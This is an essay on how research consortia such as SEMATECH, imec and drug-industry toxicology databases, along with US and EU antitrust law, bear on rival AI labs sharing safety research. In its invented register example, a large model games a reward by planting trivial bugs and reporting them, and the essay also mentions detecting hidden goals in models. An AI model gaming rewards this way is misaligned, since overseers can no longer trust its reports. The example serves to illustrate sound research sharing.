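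This figure is less reliable than it looks, because Flamm and Wang obtained some of the original data for *SEMATECH Revisited* and could not reproduce many of the published results. An estimate that counted every firm equally fell from 1.04 percentage points to 0.01, while one that gave larger firms more weight stayed at 1.53.

The comparison group was also a poor match. All six members were among 11 firms that made a broad range of chips. The other 60 firms included companies that designed chips but did not make them, makers of simple components, and 12 firms not directly involved in producing semiconductors. When Flamm and Wang compared only the broad chip makers, the estimated reductions were no longer statistically significant. Adding 46 firms and five more years of data did not produce stable results. Flamm and Wang still thought the data suggested that SEMATECH had reduced its members'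 spending somewhat.

### Less duplication or less research

Even a reliable estimate of lower spending would not show that the members had avoided duplication, because they could also have spent less by cutting useful research. In d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model, for example, joint planning reduces research when spillovers are small.

Sharing research can also increase spending. Flamm and Wang describe two companies that need the same preliminary research before developing their own products. Suppose the preliminary work costs $30 million, the final development costs each firm $10 million, and each product would earn $35 million. Neither firm will spend $40 million alone. If they split the preliminary work, each pays $25 million and both go ahead, so total research spending rises from nothing to $50 million. The firms have avoided paying for the preliminary work twice, but a study of spending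 would show no saving.

Distinguishing less duplication from less research requires knowing whether the members learned as much as before. Irwin and Klenow looked at labour productivity, but it varied too much from year to year to tell. They also found that membership raised profits as a share of sales by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. They regard this as broadly consistent with shared research, but the gain is several times the estimated saving, so something else probably helped the members too.

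They also asked all 14 current and former members directly, and five replied. Three said that SEMATECH had not changed their total research spending, and two said that it had let them spend less by making their research more efficient. Those two replies may be the most direct evidence that SEMATECH reduced duplication.

### What members thought it was worth

Members were mostly satisfied. Irwin and Klenow cite a 1991 GAO survey in which executives at member companies found the work on evaluating equipment, designing factories and controlling defects especially useful. They also cite a report that Intel, which contributed about $17 million a year, believed it had saved $200–300 million through better production. Albert Link, David Teece and William Finan calculated members' rate of return on a sample of projects completed by April 1993. Flamm and Wang point out that this study did not measure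 the effect on members' own research budgets or whether the benefits to the public justified the public spending.

The companies' later behaviour is more persuasive than their opinions. When public funding ended in 1996, the remaining members kept SEMATECH going and paid more than before. They evidently thought it was worth the money, whether because it prevented duplication or because it gave them better equipment.

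Joint research between rivals can cost more than it earns. Adams and Link studied 142 joint ventures, with 397 partner firms, that began between 1991 and 2001 under a US programme that paid half their costs. On average, revenue from new products fell far short of what the ventures had cost. Adams and Link attribute this largely to partners who were potential competitors, because they lost intellectual property to each other and avoided developing products together. They expect better results from ventures between suppliers and customers, the arrangement SEMATECH had moved towards.

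### Firms that left and firms that never joined

LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving SEMATECH, and Harris followed a year later. All three complained that the consortium had abandoned its original aim of developing processes for advanced chips and was giving money to equipment companies instead. The change had made cooperation easier for most members, but it ended the work these three had joined for.

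Small firms complained about the cost of joining. Because of the limits on dues, a company with $20 million in sales would have paid 5% of that, while one with $5 billion paid 0.3%. GAO interviewed executives at ten chip makers outside SEMATECH, and most said they could not afford to join. The ten companies had generally benefited slightly at most from SEMATECH's work, though half of the executives thought it was improving the industry's competitive position at least moderately. Reason's *Dram Scam* (1992) argued that even precompetitive research has winners and losers.

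It is also hard to know how much SEMATECH contributed to the American industry's recovery. The dollar had fallen, a trade agreement with Japan had weakened foreign competition, and demand had shifted from memory chips to microprocessors. Irwin and Klenow think these changes may explain most of the recovery.

### How imec divides ownership

imec, a research centre that the government of Flanders founded in Leuven, Belgium, in 1984, offers a different design. It has its own researchers and sets up programmes on problems that chip makers expect to face some years later. Companies pay to join a programme and can send staff to work in it. They do not have to agree on a single agenda for the whole centre, because each company joins only the programmes it wants.

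The contracts sort results into groups:

- **Shared results** belong to imec, and every partner in the programme receives a licence to use them.
- **Jointly owned results** belong to imec and the partner whose staff helped to produce them. Either can use them without paying the other.
- **Private results** belong to one partner alone. They usually come from separate work on that company's own products.

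A partner therefore knows before joining which kinds of results it will have to share, whereas SEMATECH's members had to argue about this after building the production lines.

### Three AI labs under imec's terms

Suppose Labs A, B and C each pay $4 million a year for an interpretability project at an independent institute. They want a tool that can find hidden goals in a model, and each sends three researchers. Under terms like imec's, ownership might work as follows:

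| What the project produces or uses | Who owns it | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| A method that the institute develops on an open model | The institute | All three labs |
| A record of the methods that failed on that model | The institute | All three labs |
| A faster version that Lab A's visiting researchers develop with institute staff | The institute and Lab A | Both owners, and Labs B and C if the contract gives them a licence |
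| Signs of a hidden goal in Lab A's unreleased model | Lab A | Lab A |
| An unpublished method that Lab A had before it joined | Lab A | Lab A, and the others if they need it to use the shared results |

If three labs split the cost of a $12 million project equally, each gets access to it for $4 million. If each would otherwise have spent $6 million on similar work, their combined spending falls from $18 million to $12 million. If each would have spent only $2 million, it rises from $6 million to $12 million. As with SEMATECH, the change in spending would not measure how much duplication the project had prevented.

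The hardest case is a failure on a private model. Suppose Lab B tries the shared method on its largest model and finds that it no longer works. This result would be private because it concerns Lab B's own product, but Lab C is about to run the same test. The contract could require each lab to report whether a shared method worked and give only a rough range for the model's size. Lab B would not have to reveal anything else about the model, and Lab C could avoid a wasted experiment.

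A lab could also tell its visiting researchers to save their best ideas until they return to the lab. The labs could agree by contract to count ideas on the project's topic as project results for some months after a researcher leaves, but this would be hard to enforce. The arrangement works best if the labs choose a topic where they have little to gain by holding back ideas.

### What chip makers had that AI labs may lack

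The chip makers bought equipment from the same suppliers, so they could work together to improve it without opening their factories to each other. Sharing suppliers helped again in the 1990s, when the industry prepared to move to 300-millimetre wafers. Intel and IBM had each led an earlier change of wafer size and found that the costs outweighed the benefit of going first. This time, 13 companies from the United States, Europe, South Korea and Taiwan worked together through SEMATECH, and ten Japanese companies formed a parallel group. Chip makers had used ten different systems for carrying the previous size of wafer. The two groups agreed on two systems for the new size, which spared suppliers much repeated design work.

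AI labs develop most of their training methods themselves, so they have no close equivalent of an equipment supplier for alignment research. The nearest are the groups that build testing tools and audit models. A joint programme to improve automated auditing would resemble SEMATECH after 1989, while one on training methods would resemble SEMATECH's first two years, because a better training method can also make a better product.

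Chip makers also agreed on technical goals. SEMATECH planned to reduce the width of the lines on a chip from 0.8 microns to 0.5 and then 0.35, and anyone could measure whether it had succeeded. The industry later drew up shared technology roadmaps. AI safety has no comparable measure of progress, and the measure that labs shared for sparse autoencoders proved a poor guide. The labs might have to develop better measures together before they could draw up a useful roadmap.

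The threat from Japan gave the chip makers a common interest because Japanese firms were ahead in manufacturing, which SEMATECH was supposed to improve. American AI labs have Chinese competitors, but those competitors are not taking their customers through better safety research. Foreign competition could just as easily make the American labs more secretive. The labs do have some common interest, because a serious accident at one might harm the reputation of all of them, but that threat is less immediate than losing sales.

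Public money, about $850 million in all, covered half of SEMATECH's costs for most of its first decade. Clark McFadden, a lawyer who chaired the discussion of Moore's account, thought the consortium probably would not have formed without the government. The Alignment Project also mixes public and company money, but it is much smaller and does not bring the labs' own researchers together.

### A joint institute for AI safety

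In *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, Ho, Barnhart, Trager and colleagues (2023) proposed a more ambitious "AI Safety Project" that would bring leading researchers together in a large international collaboration. One model for it was CERN, the European physics laboratory. The project would give researchers computing power and access to advanced AI models so that they could work on safety at a scale few institutions could afford alone.

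They raised two objections to their own proposal. The project might draw safety researchers away from the labs that build frontier models, where their work may have the most influence. Using temporary staff, as SEMATECH did, would reduce this problem because the researchers would return to their employers. But a lab with a small safety team might still be unable to spare anyone for a year, just as small chip makers said they couldn't spare their best engineers.

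The other objection is that researchers need access to advanced models, and with enough access they could copy a model or learn how its developer trained it. IBM and AT&T gave SEMATECH real chip designs, and AI labs could similarly provide older models that are no longer commercially sensitive. Researchers could use these to develop and test many tools, but the labs themselves would have to run experiments on dangers that appear only in the newest models and decide what to tell the institute.

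## Shared safety data in the drug industry

Drug companies pool part of what they know about how drugs cause harm, while keeping their laboratories separate and their drug candidates secret. SEMATECH and imec, by contrast, brought engineers from rival companies into one building.

Drug companies test new compounds on animals before giving them to people. *Inroads to Predict in Vivo Toxicology* (Briggs, Cases and colleagues, 2012) estimates that about 35% of drug projects fail because these studies reveal a toxic effect. Companies seldom publish the results. *Value of shared preclinical safety studies* (Briggs, Barber and colleagues, 2014) explains that a company may still be working on related compounds and not want competitors to see the chemistry. Journals also have little interest in routine toxicology reports. A rival can therefore spend years on a similar compound before finding the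 same toxic effect.

Companies could hardly use their own old results either, because most of the reports were on paper or in scanned files. In 2012, none of the thirteen large companies planning to pool their reports could say which kind of liver damage was most common in its own rat studies.

A toxicology report contains a compound's chemical structure, which is the valuable secret, and a record of how the compound affected the test animals. A company can share the record and withhold the structure, but the record is then less useful, because chemists at other companies need the structure to judge whether their own compounds are likely to have the same effects.

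### Testing each other's kidney markers

The Predictive Safety Testing Consortium, founded in 2006, avoids much of this problem by sharing tests for harm. The US nonprofit Critical Path Institute (C-Path) runs it. Drug companies had developed new safety tests, but according to C-Path's *Predictive Safety Testing Consortium* page, their methods often differed and no independent party had validated them, so regulators didn't know which to prefer. A company gains little from a private test that regulators don't trust.

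The consortium's first success was with kidney damage. The two standard blood tests, for creatinine and urea nitrogen, often miss early injury. Technology Networks' *FDA, European Medicines Agency to Consider Additional Test Results* reports that Merck and Novartis found new markers in urine, tested them and passed the findings to the other members for further study. The members considered 22 markers and in 2007 submitted data on seven to the American and European regulators.

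Researchers at three sites had given rats compounds that damage the kidney, and others that don't, and measured the new markers in the rats' urine. They then examined the kidney tissue under a microscope and found that some of the markers matched the visible damage better than the old blood tests did.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) accepted all seven markers for voluntary use in rat studies, alongside the old tests. Its reviewers had reservations about the evidence (Blank, De Felice and colleagues, 2009, *Review of Qualification Data for Biomarkers of Nephrotoxicity*). The sites had tested each marker with 5 to 16 toxic compounds, but only two of these compounds, and none of the harmless ones, had been tested at all three sites. Dividing the compounds among the sites had saved work but left few results checked by a second site.

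European and Japanese regulators accepted the seven markers too. In 2018 the FDA qualified a panel of six urine markers, some of them new, for early trials in healthy volunteers. Researchers may use the panel to compare groups on different doses, but not to monitor one person. C-Path says members have shared more than 90 animal studies and more than ten clinical studies to support this and later work. Once the FDA has qualified a marker for a purpose, any drug developer can use it for that purpose without submitting the evidence again.

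The process has been slow, however. The consortium's latest success is GLDH, a blood marker that can reveal liver damage in people whose muscle disease interferes with the usual tests. A lead researcher told C-Path (2025) that getting from the first study to qualification took more than ten years. Judging by the dates in its *Drug Development Tool Qualification Determination* (2025), the FDA spent nearly two of those years reviewing the final package.

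Other applicants have done no better. Friends of Cancer Research's *The Biomarker Qualification Program* found that the FDA had accepted 61 projects into its programme by July 2025 and qualified eight markers. Early-stage reviews typically took about twice as long as the agency's targets. The programme qualified nothing between 2018 and November 2025, according to AgencyIQ's *With new incubator, FDA aims to bolster biomarker capabilities*. Such delays would matter more for AI, because a safety test for AI models could be obsolete in much less than ten years, while a rat's kidney changes little in that time.

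### Old toxicology reports in one database

The eTOX project pooled the reports themselves. It had €18.7 million in funding and ran from January 2010 to December 2016 under the Innovative Medicines Initiative, a partnership between the European Union and the drug industry. Thirteen drug companies took part, along with universities and small software firms. By the end, the database held 8,196 studies of 1,947 compounds, as Sanz, Pognan and colleagues report in *Legacy data sharing to improve drug safety assessment*.

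The companies first picked out suitable reports and got permission from their own lawyers and research managers to release them. Most of the data then had to go into the database by hand. Lhasa Limited, a British charity that already ran shared databases for the industry, hosted it as an "honest broker", or trusted intermediary. Each company chose how much others could see:

| Class of data | Who had access |
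|---|---|
| Public | Anyone |
| Non-confidential shared | All members of the project |
| Confidential shared | The owner and Lhasa, plus any model builder who signed a secrecy agreement with the owner |
| In-house | The owner only |

A company could also put a study in the shared class but withhold the compound's structure. Members could see the structures of 75% of the compounds and only the animal results for the rest. All members promised not to try to work out the hidden structures.

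Companies had used so many names for the same kinds of damage that the project had to map 105,000 terms to 7,300 standard ones. AI labs would have the same problem on a smaller scale, since two teams may describe the same misbehaviour in different words.

Briggs and colleagues described in 2014 how one company used the database. Two of its drug candidates had caused the same unusual blood changes in rats. Both contained a benzoic acid group, and the chemists wondered whether removing it would help. In the database, 18% of compounds with this group had caused blood changes, compared with 26% of all compounds. This was weak evidence that the group was harmless, because only about a dozen compounds contained it.

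A second, more useful search looked for the particular combination of blood changes and found 20 compounds. Two had structures similar to the company's candidates and acted on a related target in the body, and one of the studies showed the same effect in dogs. This made the drugs' intended action the more likely cause, so redesigning them without the benzoic acid group would probably have been wasted work. The chemists learned this from another company's old results without testing any more animals, just as Lab B could learn from Lab A's memo.

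The database also gave a rare measurement of overlap. One member found that for more than 15% of the stored compounds, other companies had already worked on the same target, according to Sanz and colleagues. Two compounds with the same target can have different effects, so the 15% figure doesn't measure wasted work.

### What the eTOX models could predict

The partners used the database and public sources to build nearly 200 models that predict a compound's effects from its structure. About half concerned safety pharmacology, which covers unwanted effects on vital functions such as the heartbeat. Others predicted how the body absorbs and gets rid of a drug, or the results of laboratory tests for organ damage. Only 12 predicted organ damage in living animals, although this had been a main aim.

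It is hard to tell how well the models work on new drugs because companies tested them on their own secret compounds and seldom published the results. *Development of an Infrastructure for the Prediction of Biological Endpoints* (Pastor, Quintana and Sanz, 2018) calls this "understandable but unfortunate". One exception was Sanofi, which published a test of a heart-rhythm model on 434 drug candidates.

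The project's biggest disappointment involved its plan to disguise the structures of compounds so that model builders could learn from a compound without knowing what it was. Its method turned each structure into a list of numbers and shuffled the list in a secret order. Members tried and failed to break the code, and models trained on the shuffled numbers were as good as those trained on the originals.

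The companies still refused to use it without outside security audits, which the project couldn't afford. Pastor and colleagues instead gave each company software to build models on its own computers. The company could export a small text file containing the finished model and no information about the compounds used to build it. The file was short enough for the company to inspect before sharing it, which apparently reassured people more than the failed code-breaking attempts did.

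### Training one model on ten companies' data

In the MELLODDY project, which ran from June 2019 to May 2022, ten drug companies used federated learning, in which each participant trains a model on its own data and shares only the resulting changes to the model. The data included over 2.6 billion measurements, covering more than 21 million molecules and 40,000 kinds of test, according to the project's main paper, *MELLODDY* (2022).

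Each company's model had two parts. The first, shared by all ten companies, learned a general way of representing molecules. The second, which stayed private, used that representation to predict the results of the company's own tests. After each training step, every company calculated how the shared part should change. *Industry-Scale Orchestrated Federated Learning for Drug Discovery* (2022) describes how the platform used cryptography to combine the ten sets of changes.

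*Splitting chemical structure data sets for federated privacy-preserving machine learning* explains that the companies considered it sensitive even to reveal which of their molecules resembled another partner's. This secrecy limits how much the design can reduce duplication, because a chemist gets a better prediction but never learns that a rival has already tried something similar.

All ten companies' models improved slightly. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* reports gains of 4% for models that classify compounds as active or inactive, and 2% for models that predict a number. These percentages are relative to the gap between the original model and a perfect one. If they mean the share of that gap closed, a model that scored 0.70 out of 1 would rise to about 0.71. Predictions about safety and how the body handles a drug improved markedly more than the rest.

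Another measure is the share of compounds for which a model can make a confident prediction. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* puts the median increase at 12%, while *Paper comment* (2023), a blog post by a former student of the project's leader, puts it at 5.5%. The blogger notes that 5.5% of a million compounds is 55,000, but that most of the new predictions were that a compound is inactive.

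It is unclear whether this was worth the cost, because the published gains are in prediction scores, not money. Suppose a company's share of the project cost $2 million and making and testing one compound costs $2,000. The company would break even if better predictions let it avoid making and testing 1,000 compounds. That is less than 2% of the blogger's 55,000 compounds, but a prediction that a compound is inactive saves money only if the company would otherwise have made and tested it.

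Companies have at least kept using the method. *Pharma Learns to Share as Their AI Demands More Data* describes a five-company pilot for drugs such as antibodies. It also describes a platform on which Eli Lilly lets other companies use its models in return for training the models on those companies' data.

### Why the companies contributed

Regulators were probably the strongest influence on the kidney project. Merck and Novartis did the early work and the other members benefited, but they could use the tests in their own applications only if regulators accepted them. Evidence from several companies made acceptance more likely, so Merck and Novartis had a reason to share even if the others gave less in return. This avoids much of the free-rider problem.

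AI labs have no regulator in this role. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI could play a similar one if it let a lab meet a requirement with a test that several labs had validated together. Labs would then have a reason to share their tests, but not necessarily their failed training methods.

Old data is only somewhat easier to give away than new data. Some drug companies considered data on marketed drugs the most sensitive, while others worried more about data on drugs still in development. A structure from an abandoned project can become valuable again if someone finds a new use for it. According to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop with multimodal AI*, companies are often still unwilling to share even failed compounds.

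The companies didn't need to contribute equal amounts either, but they did need to see others contributing. Sanz and colleagues credit both a "snowball effect" and the trust that members built up by working together. Only members could use the full eTOX database, so companies had to join to get all the data. A neutral host helped because no company had to hand its files to a competitor. Public money also paid for some of the work. For example, the US health department provides 56% of C-Path's funding.

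eTOX's members were willing to continue. Its successor, eTRANSAFE, shared over 10,000 studies, according to *A Simple Framework for Collaborative Development of Predictive Models*.

### A register of failed safety methods

AI labs could copy the eTOX design with a register of safety methods that failed. Federated learning would suit this register poorly because the labs may have only a few hundred failed methods between them, and BioCentury's *Federated learning tests its limits in drug discovery* (2026) notes that the technique can't make up for a shortage of observations across a whole industry. With so few entries, researchers could read them directly.

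In the invented case of the three labs, Lab A's entry might look like this:

| Field | Lab A's entry | Who sees it | Does it reveal training secrets? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problem | Coding models don't admit their mistakes | All contributing labs | No |
| Method | Reward the model for pointing out flaws in its own code | All contributing labs | Not if the idea is already public |
| Result | Worked on small models, but a large one planted trivial bugs and reported those | All contributing labs | No |
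| Evidence | Number of runs, and how Lab A measured the failure | All contributing labs | Only if the test itself is secret |
| Suspected cause | Planting a bug was easier than finding one | All contributing labs, once Lab A has checked the wording | Sometimes |
| Model size | The exact size at which the method failed | The intermediary, while other labs see a broad range | Yes |
| Reward and timing | How large the reward was, and at what stage of training Lab A used it | The intermediary | Yes |
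| Data and computing | Where the coding tasks came from, and how many chips the training took | Lab A only | Yes |
| Source | Lab A, with a contact person | The intermediary | No, but it shows what Lab A is working on |

The entry should record where the method worked as well as where it failed. It should also include the number of runs, so that one unlucky trial doesn't discourage every lab from using a good method. If Lab B tries the method anyway, it should add its own result to the entry.

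Some of the secret fields are among the most useful. Lab B wants to know whether the method failed because Lab A made the reward too large, in which case a smaller one might be worth trying. Lab B could send the intermediary the model size and reward it intends to use. The intermediary would compare these with Lab A's and reply only whether Lab A's failure covered those conditions.

Even these answers leak information if Lab B can ask enough questions. Suppose Lab B knows only that Lab A's method began to fail at some size between 1 billion and 1 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. That range spans about ten doublings, and each yes-or-no answer can cut it to half as many, so four answers would narrow the size to within a factor of two. If Lab B could ask only one question per entry, the largest possible size would still be about 32 times the smallest.

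The labs would also have to trust the intermediary. The eTOX companies rejected a method of disguising their data even though nobody had managed to break it, so a register should have money for outside security audits from the start. The register should also begin with new memos, because extracting data from old reports was the slowest part of eTOX, and a researcher who has just written a memo can fill in the fields while the details are fresh.

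The register could take little labour to run. If three labs each add 50 entries a year and each entry takes a day, that is about 7 person-months of work. Two full-time staff at the intermediary would bring the total to 31. Lab A's memo would have saved each of the other labs 18 person-months, so preventing two such repeats a year would save more labour than the register uses. This estimate leaves out the audits, the time spent reading entries and the computing saved.

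## What antitrust law allows competitors to share

Rival labs would have to agree with each other to set up a register of failed safety methods, and US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. The main rule is section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Nearly any contract restrains trade a little. For example, a firm that promises to buy all its chips from one supplier can't buy them from another. Courts therefore read section 1 as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they have two main tests for what is unreasonable.

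The per se rule makes some agreements between competitors illegal whatever their purpose or effect. These include agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or territories, or produce less.

The rule of reason covers most other agreements. Courts use it in most US antitrust cases (Felstead, 2025, *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*). Whoever sues must first show that the agreement harms competition, for instance by raising prices or slowing innovation. The companies can answer that it also helps competition, perhaps by bringing a better product to market sooner. Even then, they can lose if they could have achieved the same benefit with less harm.

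Section 1 applies only to agreements, and a lab that reads a rival's paper and cancels a similar project hasn't made one. Companies can even watch each other and behave alike without breaking section 1, as long as they have no understanding to do so.

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce the law, but states, customers and competitors can also sue, so labs can face lawsuits even if federal officials don't object to their agreement. Private plaintiffs who win normally receive triple damages. If an illegal agreement between labs cost customers $50 million, the labs would owe $150 million plus the customers' legal fees.

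### Why safety is a weak defence

In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court considered whether public safety can justify an agreement not to compete. The society's code of ethics barred competitive bidding, so a client had to choose an engineer before discussing the fee. The society argued that bidding would lead engineers to offer low prices and then do inferior work, which could endanger the public.

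The court ruled that this was no defence even if it was true. Under the rule of reason, companies can't argue "that competition itself is unreasonable". The justices thought an exception for potentially dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. An industry that wants an exception has to ask Congress for one, and a 2026 bill on AI safety would provide one.

The engineers' argument closely resembles a common argument for slowing down AI development, which is that labs cut corners on safety because they are racing each other. Labs that agreed to compete less for this reason would be relying on the defence that the court rejected. They would do better to argue that a joint project improves their products, for example that sharing jailbreaks gives customers more secure models.

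### When an exchange of information becomes unlawful

Companies can also break section 1 by exchanging information, even if they never agree on what to do with it. In *United States v. Container Corporation* (1969), makers of cardboard boxes told each other on request what they had last charged or quoted a particular customer. The Supreme Court found that this had stabilised prices. In 1978 the Court said that exchanging prices is not illegal per se, because it can make a market more efficient. Judges therefore have to look at the industry and the kind of information exchanged.

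*Todd v. Exxon* (2001), an appeals court decision about oil companies that compared salaries, lists some factors judges consider. An exchange is riskier if a few companies dominate the market, and if the information is current, reveals what particular companies are doing and is not public.

By these standards, sharing Lab A's memo about a failed training method has some risky features, because there are few frontier labs and the memo is secret and describes one company's work. But it reports a finished experiment, and a rival can't use it to work out what Lab A will charge or when it will release its next model. Felstead is more concerned about future prices, product strategies, customer data and planned release dates. He also warns that a lab with access to a rival's unreleased model might infer some of these.

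A register should therefore exclude planned releases and prices. Its entries need to report what happened in an experiment, which rarely requires mentioning the lab's plans.

### The joint-research statute

In 1984, Congress passed what is now the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, after companies complained that the threat of lawsuits was holding back joint research. The law later helped SEMATECH. Congress extended it to joint production in 1993 and to standards organisations in 2004.

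The U.S. *National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993* defines a joint venture broadly, to include experiments, theoretical analysis, testing prototypes, and collecting and exchanging research information. Felstead thinks the definition would probably cover labs that exchange technical benchmarks or jointly design methods for red-teaming (organised attempts to make a model misbehave).

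Joint ventures under the statute get three kinds of protection:

- **The rule of reason.** A court can't treat the joint research as illegal per se.
- **Single damages.** A plaintiff who wins recovers the actual loss plus interest and legal fees. In the example above, the labs would owe $50 million in damages, not $150 million.
- **Legal fees.** The companies can recover their own legal costs if the claim against them was frivolous or in bad faith.

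According to a Justice Department manual, the rule of reason and the provisions on fees apply automatically. To limit liability to single damages, a member of the venture must notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing a written agreement. The notification names the members and describes the project's aims. One of the agencies then publishes the names and a general description of the project, and keeps the rest confidential. The venture must report any change of membership within 90 days of the change.

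The statute does not make joint research immune from antitrust law, and it gives members no protection for dividing markets or for exchanging price, cost or sales information that the project doesn't need. It also doesn't protect restrictions on members' outside research, unless they are reasonably required to stop members from misusing secret information or the project's results.

This last exclusion affects how labs can avoid duplication. In the earlier example of ten candidate methods, three labs could divide the list as tasks in a joint project. If they also promised not to test each other's methods on their own, the statute probably wouldn't protect that promise, though it wouldn't automatically be illegal. They could instead leave each lab free to repeat any test, as SEMATECH's members were free to do their own research, and rely on each lab's reluctance to waste chip time.

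### Why the statute suits formal projects

The rule-of-reason guarantee applies to companies "making or performing a contract", and Felstead points out that this may exclude less formal cooperation. Two researchers who compare failed experiments after a conference talk have no contract, and a lab that discovers a dangerous jailbreak won't want to negotiate one before warning its competitors.

Labs could partly solve this by signing a standing agreement to exchange failed safety methods and newly found flaws. A researcher's message to a rival lab could then count as carrying out the contract. The labs would have to describe the exchange broadly in their notification, because the limit on damages applies only to conduct the notification covers. They would also have to train researchers to keep product plans out of their messages.

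The Frontier Model Forum's members took about a year to settle the terms of such an agreement, but after that they could share warnings without negotiating a new one each time.

### Advice from the government

A company can ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which gives the department's view of a proposed project. The department may reply that it doesn't intend to sue, that it would sue, or that it declines to state its intentions. The letter covers only the department's present intention, so the department can later change its position, and other plaintiffs can sue regardless.

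In 2000 the department used this procedure to tell the Electric Power Research Institute, a research organisation for electricity companies, that it didn't intend to challenge a plan to exchange cybersecurity information. The plan prohibited discussion of prices, purchasing and future product innovation. AI labs could easily copy the restrictions on prices and purchasing, but the restriction on product innovation would be harder to copy because a new safety method may also be a future product feature.

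Felstead sees no legal barrier to AI labs making a request. He suggests they may not have done so because the department could decline to state its intentions, which would leave them more uncertain than before.

Until recently, companies also had general guidelines on working with competitors, which the Justice Department and the FTC issued in 2000. The guidelines described "safety zones" where the agencies would normally presume a collaboration lawful. One covered joint research if at least three other independent research efforts could serve as close substitutes. Felstead doubts this would have helped frontier labs. If Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI worked together on alignment, it would be hard to find three comparable programmes outside the group.

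The agencies withdrew the guidelines in December 2024 and had not replaced them by May 2026, when ITIF, a technology think tank, submitted its *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission*. According to ITIF, the agencies said the guidelines "no longer provide reliable guidance". On 23 February 2026 the agencies asked the public whether they should write new ones. Their questions covered information and data sharing, according to Arnold & Porter's *Antitrust Agency Insights* (2026), and Cadwalader's *In a Once-in-a-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* mentions AI as a possible subject.

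Felstead argues that this uncertainty discourages labs from cooperating, even though most of their joint projects would probably survive the rule of reason. Anthropic did ask for clearer antitrust guidance in 2024. But Felstead gives no example of a safety project that a lab dropped for legal reasons, and the labs' two best-known exchanges came after the agencies withdrew the guidelines. The Forum's members signed their agreement in March 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models that summer. Legal uncertainty may have slowed or narrowed such exchanges, but it didn't prevent them.

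### How American carmakers shared pollution research

In January 1969 the Justice Department sued General Motors, Ford, Chrysler, American Motors and their trade association over joint work on pollution controls. The federal government had encouraged carmakers to work together on these devices, according to Time's *Autos Cooperation or Conspiracy*.

The companies had agreed in 1955 to license each other's patents on the devices. Real (1973), the judge in a group of later lawsuits, explains in *In re Multidistrict Vehicle Air Pollution* that the agreement also required them to exchange technical data. No company could publish its results or offer a new device to the public unless the others consented.

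The carmakers defended the programme by claiming that cooperation had spared them many of the failures they would have met separately. The same argument supports sharing Lab A's memo. Real called the programme's results "less than spectacular".

The government accused the carmakers of conspiring to eliminate competition in developing and installing pollution controls. One example was a $5 to $10 device that feeds unburned gases from the crankcase back into the engine. The carmakers fitted it to all their cars from the 1963 models onwards. The government alleged that they could have done so a year earlier but had agreed to wait.

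In State of Washington's *Motion for Leave to File Complaint and Complaint* (1970), fifteen states alleged more specifically that at least some carmakers would have been willing to install the device nationally on 1962 models if there had been no industry-wide agreement against it. If that is right, the shared research had already produced a working device, and the agreement on timing delayed its national installation.

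The government also alleged that executives had said it was "technologically impossible" to fit new exhaust controls to all 1966 models. The carmakers installed such controls after companies outside the industry developed similar ones. Outsiders could do the same for AI safety only if they had access to frontier models.

No court decided whether these accusations were true. A grand jury had investigated for 18 months without indicting anyone, according to the U.S. District Court for the Central District of California in *United States v. Automobile Manufacturers Ass'n* (1970). The carmakers settled in October 1969 without admitting liability. In 1973 Judge Real dismissed 34 related cases, mostly from states and cities that wanted the companies to fit pollution controls to cars already sold. He ruled that courts could use antitrust law to restore competition but not to clean the air. He also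 noted that exchanging patent licences was not illegal in itself.

Chrysler had warned that the government's charges would "inevitably inhibit" joint work on pollution. Under the settlement, the companies could no longer share confidential information about emission controls, according to a published summary of an order by Curtis (1981) in *United States v. Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association of the United States*. The court relaxed the terms in its *Modified Final Judgment* (1982). The carmakers could again do lawful joint research, but they still couldn't agree to delay installing an emission-control device. They also had to send the Justice Department a copy of any agreement to restrict publicity about their research.

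### Europe's research exemption and the German carmakers

EU law also prohibits agreements that restrict competition, but a 2023 regulation exempts many joint research projects. Competitors generally qualify if their combined market share is no more than 25% and all of them can use the results. They may agree not to do the same research separately while the project lasts, so the exemption is more generous than the US statute on this point. But the leading AI labs' combined share could exceed 25%, depending on how regulators define the market. The labs would then have to show that their project was lawful without the exemption.

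In July 2021 the European Commission fined German carmakers over their cooperation on cleaner diesel engines. The engines used AdBlue, a liquid that helps convert harmful nitrogen oxides in the exhaust into nitrogen and water. Cleaning the exhaust more thoroughly uses more AdBlue, so the car needs a larger tank or more frequent refills.

Daimler, BMW and the Volkswagen group coordinated the size of their AdBlue tanks and how far a car could go between refills, and exchanged estimates of average AdBlue consumption. The infringement lasted from June 2009 to October 2014, according to the European Commission's *Case AT.40178* (2021), a letter from its competition department to the companies.

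The companies had the technology to clean exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. By coordinating tank sizes, they removed uncertainty about whether a rival would exceed the legal requirement, as EUbusiness' *EU fines Daimler, VW EUR 875m for colluding on emissions cleaning* (2021) reports. The carmakers argued that they wanted to make refilling convenient for customers, according to CarExpert's *BMW, Volkswagen fined by the EU for collusion*. They still acknowledged their part in the cartel and settled.

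Volkswagen paid about €502 million and BMW about €373 million. Daimler avoided a fine of roughly €727 million because it had reported the cartel. The Commission reduced all the fines by 20% because it had never before treated an agreement on technical development as a cartel, according to Reed Smith's *EC imposes €875 million cartel fine on car manufacturers* (2021).

The Commission's letter is especially useful because it also lists eight kinds of cooperation that the competition department saw no reason to investigate further. Several have close parallels in AI safety:

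| What the carmakers did together | The Commission's response | A similar step for AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Coordinated tank sizes and refill ranges | Fines | Agree on how much a safeguard may add to a model's running cost |
| Developed dosing software that each company adjusted for its own cars | No further investigation | Share the code for a misuse detector, with each lab choosing its own settings |
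| Concentrated joint work on one type of cleaning system, while each stayed free to develop others | No further investigation | Study one safety method together, while each lab stays free to try others |
| Set minimum quality requirements for parts, which each company could exceed | No further investigation | Agree on a minimum test |
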